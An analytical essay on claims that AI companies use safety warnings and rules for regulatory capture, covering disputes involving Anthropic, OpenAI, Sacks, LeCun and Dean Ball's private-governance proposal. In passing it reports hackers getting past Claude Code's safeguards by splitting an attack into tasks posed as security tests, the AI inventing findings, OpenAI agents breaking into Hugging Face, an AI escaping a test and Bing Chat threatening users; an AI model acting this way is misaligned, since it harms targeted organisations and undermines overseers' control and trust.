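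Many researchers fear that regulatory capture will produce too little regulation. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly about weak rules, missing rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) calls the industry's influence an emergency. The AI Accountability Lab's summary of that study, which has the same title, reports that in 100 articles the researchers found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of capture. They chose articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits, when lobbying was probably most intense. A case could fit a pattern without changing any rule, so the count shows that companies often try to influence policy, but not how often they succeed.

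### David Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was also "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

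Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption and that start-ups were among its most important customers. He said he preferred a single national standard, but had supported the California bill because Congress was moving too slowly.

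Sacks's claim about Anthropic's responsibility for state AI laws is weak. When he wrote, only one of the many new state AI laws was a frontier safety law. California's legislators had also passed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, when Anthropic's support was hesitant. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei as saying the company was "not certain" the bill's benefits outweighed its costs.

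But Anthropic had also opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked the broad laws that do burden small firms. Amodei objected that the moratorium offered no federal alternative. A start-up worried about Colorado's original act could still fairly complain that Anthropic helped defeat a measure that would have protected it, though 99 senators also voted against the moratorium.

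The dispute returned in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture and warned that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval. (The DMV licenses drivers in many American states.) The warning about queues is a reasonable objection to licensing, but not to SB 53.

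Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But it is weak evidence of how much competition would remain among frontier developers, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

### Yann LeCun and the espionage report

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on an operation it had detected that September. The company said hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. They got round its safeguards by dividing the attack into small tasks and presenting them as legitimate security tests. According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made other important decisions.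 Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* reports that four of the intrusions succeeded.

Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation in response to Anthropic's paper on an AI cyberattack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

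Outside experts mostly accepted that hackers had used AI, but many doubted that it had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes three academics. Mike Wilkes of Columbia and New York University thought the attacks themselves were trivial, but found it alarming that AI had largely coordinated them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found several details convincing, including that the AI had invented findings the hackers had to correct, though he suspected that Anthropic had overstated the AI's independence. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen thought that people had supervised the critical decisions and that ordinary scripts could have achieved similar efficiency.

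Some security specialists were harsher. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users.

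Others took the report at face value. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify about it, and Lee writes in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, that the attack "actually happened". But a hearing where Anthropic testifies can't independently confirm the company's account.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent also depends on what counts as work. If a model runs 990 scans and a person makes ten decisions, the model has done 99 per cent of the actions, but the person may have made all the important choices.

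The doubts about the evidence are better supported than LeCun's theory of Anthropic's motives. The hackers used Anthropic's own closed model, which makes the incident an awkward example for a company trying to discredit open ones. It could still support a case against open models, because Anthropic was able to detect the hackers and cut them off, which no developer could have done if they had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers. Anthropic was also not the only source for the general claim. The Stack notes that a month earlier the security firm Volexity had reported that hackers it believed to be linked to China were using AI, and that Volexity had published the technical details that Anthropic left out.

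### Warnings as advertising

LeCun made a similar complaint in 2026 about the alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, calling it "BS from self-delusion". Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports that he was responding to Aisle, an AI security company that said smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis.

Independent tests are a better guide to the models' abilities than either company's statements. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that GPT-5.5 appeared similarly capable to Mythos, or slightly worse. The abilities Anthropic warned about were therefore real, though OpenAI soon came close to matching them.

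A warning from an independent tester can be stronger evidence of danger than one from the developer. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer would warn her 95 per cent of the time if it were dangerous, and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract customers. A warning from the developer should therefore raise her estimate only to about 12 per cent. If an outside tester detects 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, a warning from the tester should raise her estimate from 10 to 50 per cent.

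If Anthropic meant its warnings as advertising, they may have hurt its business. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made the company suspend two of its models. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes a letter in which security leaders objected that people could replicate the disputed capability with other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. A company that had captured its regulator would not expect that regulator to take its best products off the market. But publicity can backfire, so the suspension doesn't show what Anthropic intended.

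### Whether companies act as capture predicts

Anthropic supported an exemption for start-ups, which a company that wanted to use regulation against them would oppose. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was also the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly. If the bill protected large developers as a group, the others should have welcomed it too.

This evidence doesn't rule out a narrower form of capture, in which a company uses rules against similarly sized rivals that do less safety work. Techdirt quotes a press report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions, which could secure the two companies' lead. An exemption for small companies wouldn't help any of these four.

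The exemption may also have been partly a defence against criticism. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes Amodei as saying the company did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition".

A company's support for audits is evidence against regulatory capture if the company can't control the auditor. In his September 12, 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, according to the news agency ANI. Because this commitment bound only Anthropic, it didn't burden competitors, though Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised to match it.

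Coordinating the pace of development is more open to suspicion. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, they would keep their positions with less effort if the agreement also bound the companies behind them, but could lose them if it didn't. Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Whether a coordinated slowdown would do this depends on which companies have to join.

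OpenAI's record is less consistent. In 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that the government license the most capable models, the kind of rule Stigler would expect an established company to want. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047. In an August 2025 letter, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Governor Newsom not to pass rules that might drive start-ups out of California. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter "misleading garbage". The letter did not name SB 53, whose heavier duties would not have applied to start-ups.

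On September 9, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. The company may have changed its mind after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It may also want one federal law to replace stricter state laws. One test would be whether OpenAI supports a federal law that lets states pass stricter ones.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants fewer new rules. Its partner Martin Casado argued in 2024 that governments should rely on existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk. The firm invests in many start-ups and in Mistral, which releases open-weight models, so this position also suits its business.

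| Company | What it has supported | How this serves its interests | What counts against capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Disclosure rules for large developers; outside evaluators | Rivals have to match work it already does | The rules bind Anthropic and exempt small firms |
| OpenAI | Mandatory national rules | A federal law might replace stricter state ones | The rules would bind OpenAI |
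| Andreessen Horowitz | Existing law until marginal risk is clear | Its start-ups avoid new costs | It isn't asking for barriers to new companies |

The claim that Anthropic used SB 53 to crush start-ups therefore fits the evidence poorly. But all three have commercial reasons for their positions, so legislators should check how any wording a company proposes would affect its closest rivals.

### Open-weight models

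Rules on open-weight models are the hardest case because the same rule could reduce a real danger and remove a competitor. A developer usually can't monitor how people use downloaded copies, and users can often strip out the safeguards with little computing power. If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, a company that keeps its model on its own servers could comply easily, but an open-weight developer couldn't.

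Closed developers would gain from a law that took open models off the market. If a business pays $1 million a year for a closed model and could run an open one for $400,000, the closed developer has to keep its price down or offer something better. Without the open model, the developer could charge more. Customers would pay the higher price even if the law were justified on safety grounds.

The argument became heated in July 2026, when the policy writer Dean Ball wrote that the Trump administration would eventually see an advantage in creating regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Sacks wondered whether Ball was "confessing to a regulatory capture strategy" or only predicting one, and accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Ball said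 he had been making a prediction.

A month later, Amodei told critics he wanted rules that "leave room" for open-weight models and also address their particular risks. That statement is too vague to test the accusation against Anthropic. A better test would be whether the company supports judging open and closed models by the same measured dangers, and restricting an open model only when outside evaluators find that it lets people do substantially more than they already can with existing models.

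### Dean Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball's (2025) proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, shows that someone can take the dangers seriously and still distrust a government regulator. He agrees that society should build safeguards at the frontier, where new dangers are likely to appear first. He uses public choice economics, which studies how officials, politicians and lobbyists respond to their own incentives.

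One risk Ball describes is ordinary regulatory capture. AI companies know more about their models than any official, so a regulator tends to rely on their judgement even if nobody is corrupt. But Ball thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He pays more attention to professions and industries that AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, doctors, banks and the media. A central regulator would give them one place to press for restrictions. Lawyers, for instance, could ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review any legal advice from AI. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

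He also doubts that a government agency could do the work well. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may not fund them properly. The Bureau of Industry and Security has lacked money and modern computer systems even though its controls on chip exports have bipartisan support.

Under Ball's alternative, a government commission would license several competing private regulators. An AI developer could choose to join one, which would set safety standards and audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that a user caused by misusing its model. This protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. The commission could withdraw a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator had certified would lose its protection. This would give developers a reason to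 avoid a regulator known as lax.

The threat to withdraw a regulator's licence is less convincing if most of the industry uses that regulator, because officials might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. Developers would also choose which regulator certifies them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies to rate them. Victims could no longer sue a certified developer over misuse, even if better safeguards would have prevented the harm.

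Ball recognises that private regulators would need to recruit from the industry. He suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many come from the industry. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers resemble his private regulators, but the largest developers would have to use the verifiers.

### Whether the rules have grown

The critics' fear of expanding powers can be checked against the laws and bills so far.

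| Change | Effect on duties | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| From California's SB 1047 to SB 53 | Lighter | No audits or shutdown requirement |
| From New York's original RAISE Act to the amended one | Lighter | Top fine cut from $30 million to $3 million |
| From SB 53 to Illinois SB 315 | Heavier | Yearly independent audit |
| From state laws to the FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Heavier | Licensed verifiers and emergency suspensions |
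| From the FRONTIER Act to Lori Trahan's rewrite (not passed) | Heavier | More incident reports; stronger state laws survive |

Duties became lighter in 2025 and early 2026, then heavier from the summer of 2026. The computing threshold has stayed at 10^26 operations in all the American laws, but the FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of some developers with only $50 million in revenue. These changes do not yet show powers growing after a law takes effect, because SB 53, the only state frontier law in force, is less than a year old.

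The laws can also apply to more companies without being amended as computing gets cheaper. To avoid this, Ball would regulate the leading companies as organisations instead of relying on the size of each model.

Government powers have grown faster through export controls. Ball points out that the Biden administration began restricting advanced chips to China in October 2022 under a policy it called "small yard, high fence". By January 2025 it was trying to regulate the spread of chips and advanced models worldwide, partly because buyers had found ways around the earlier rules. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the worldwide rule, so the expansion was reversible, but a year later it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

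### Opponents' interests and the demand for proof

A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, and opponents of regulation have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and LeCun worked for a company that distributed open models. Opponents also appeal to fears about national security. Sacks warned that an AI regulator would "handicap" the United States against China. Amodei used the same fear in 2025 to argue for keeping American chips out of Chinese data centres, a policy that also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States in some areas, such as labelling AI-generated content.

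Opponents of regulation often ask for stronger evidence before governments act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that this demand can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence. Microsoft never published a report explaining what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. If only the developer has the information, and no law requires it to share any, legislators may never get the proof they are waiting for.

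Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because reports and outside assessments produce evidence. Of the 15 such measures they list, the United States fully met only one in February 2025, a government AI institute. SB 53 has since added others in California, including incident reports and whistleblower protection.

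They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed links to companies that regulation might affect. Those links should have been disclosed, but they don't refute the argument for more evidence. And tobacco companies were disputing much stronger evidence than anyone has about AI catastrophe.

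Some critics see reporting rules as a slippery slope, but Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. The FRONTIER Act partly fits this account, because one of its sponsors cited an AI system's escape from a test that week. But their reply depends on governments responding mainly to evidence. According to Ball, officials and lobbyists may also use a reporting system for purposes unrelated to safety. Casper and colleagues call the cost of extra paperwork "practically negligible", which is plausible for OpenAI but not for every company that might cross a fixed threshold.

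### Limiting capture and the growth of powers

An expiry date makes legislators vote again on whether a rule is still worth having. This is useful for AI regulation because a duty that makes sense now may be pointless in five years. But legislators can renew powers out of habit. Congress set many surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. A law could require an independent review before each vote that covers, among other things, how often officials used a power and what they found. Expiry dates are better suited to emergency powers, such as the suspensions in the FRONTIER Act, than to basic incident reporting, because they also give companies another chance to defeat a rule that works.

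Narrow thresholds protect small companies only if legislators keep them up to date. Under SB 53, a state department reviews the law's definitions each year and recommends changes, but the legislature decides whether to make them. This helps prevent the threshold from gradually covering every company and the department from widening its own authority. New York's regulator has broader power, which makes that state's law easier to update but also easier to expand. For this reason, Ball would not give his proposed commission broad rule-making power.

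Independent evidence helps against all three abuses. Government testers and auditors with no stake in the result can check whether a warning is advertising, whether a proposed rule targets a real danger, and whether an emergency power is still needed. The researchers who interviewed the 17 experts recommend building technical expertise in government and finding non-industry funding for AI research. Illinois has rules on auditors' independence, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A public body could remove that incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee charged to all large developers.
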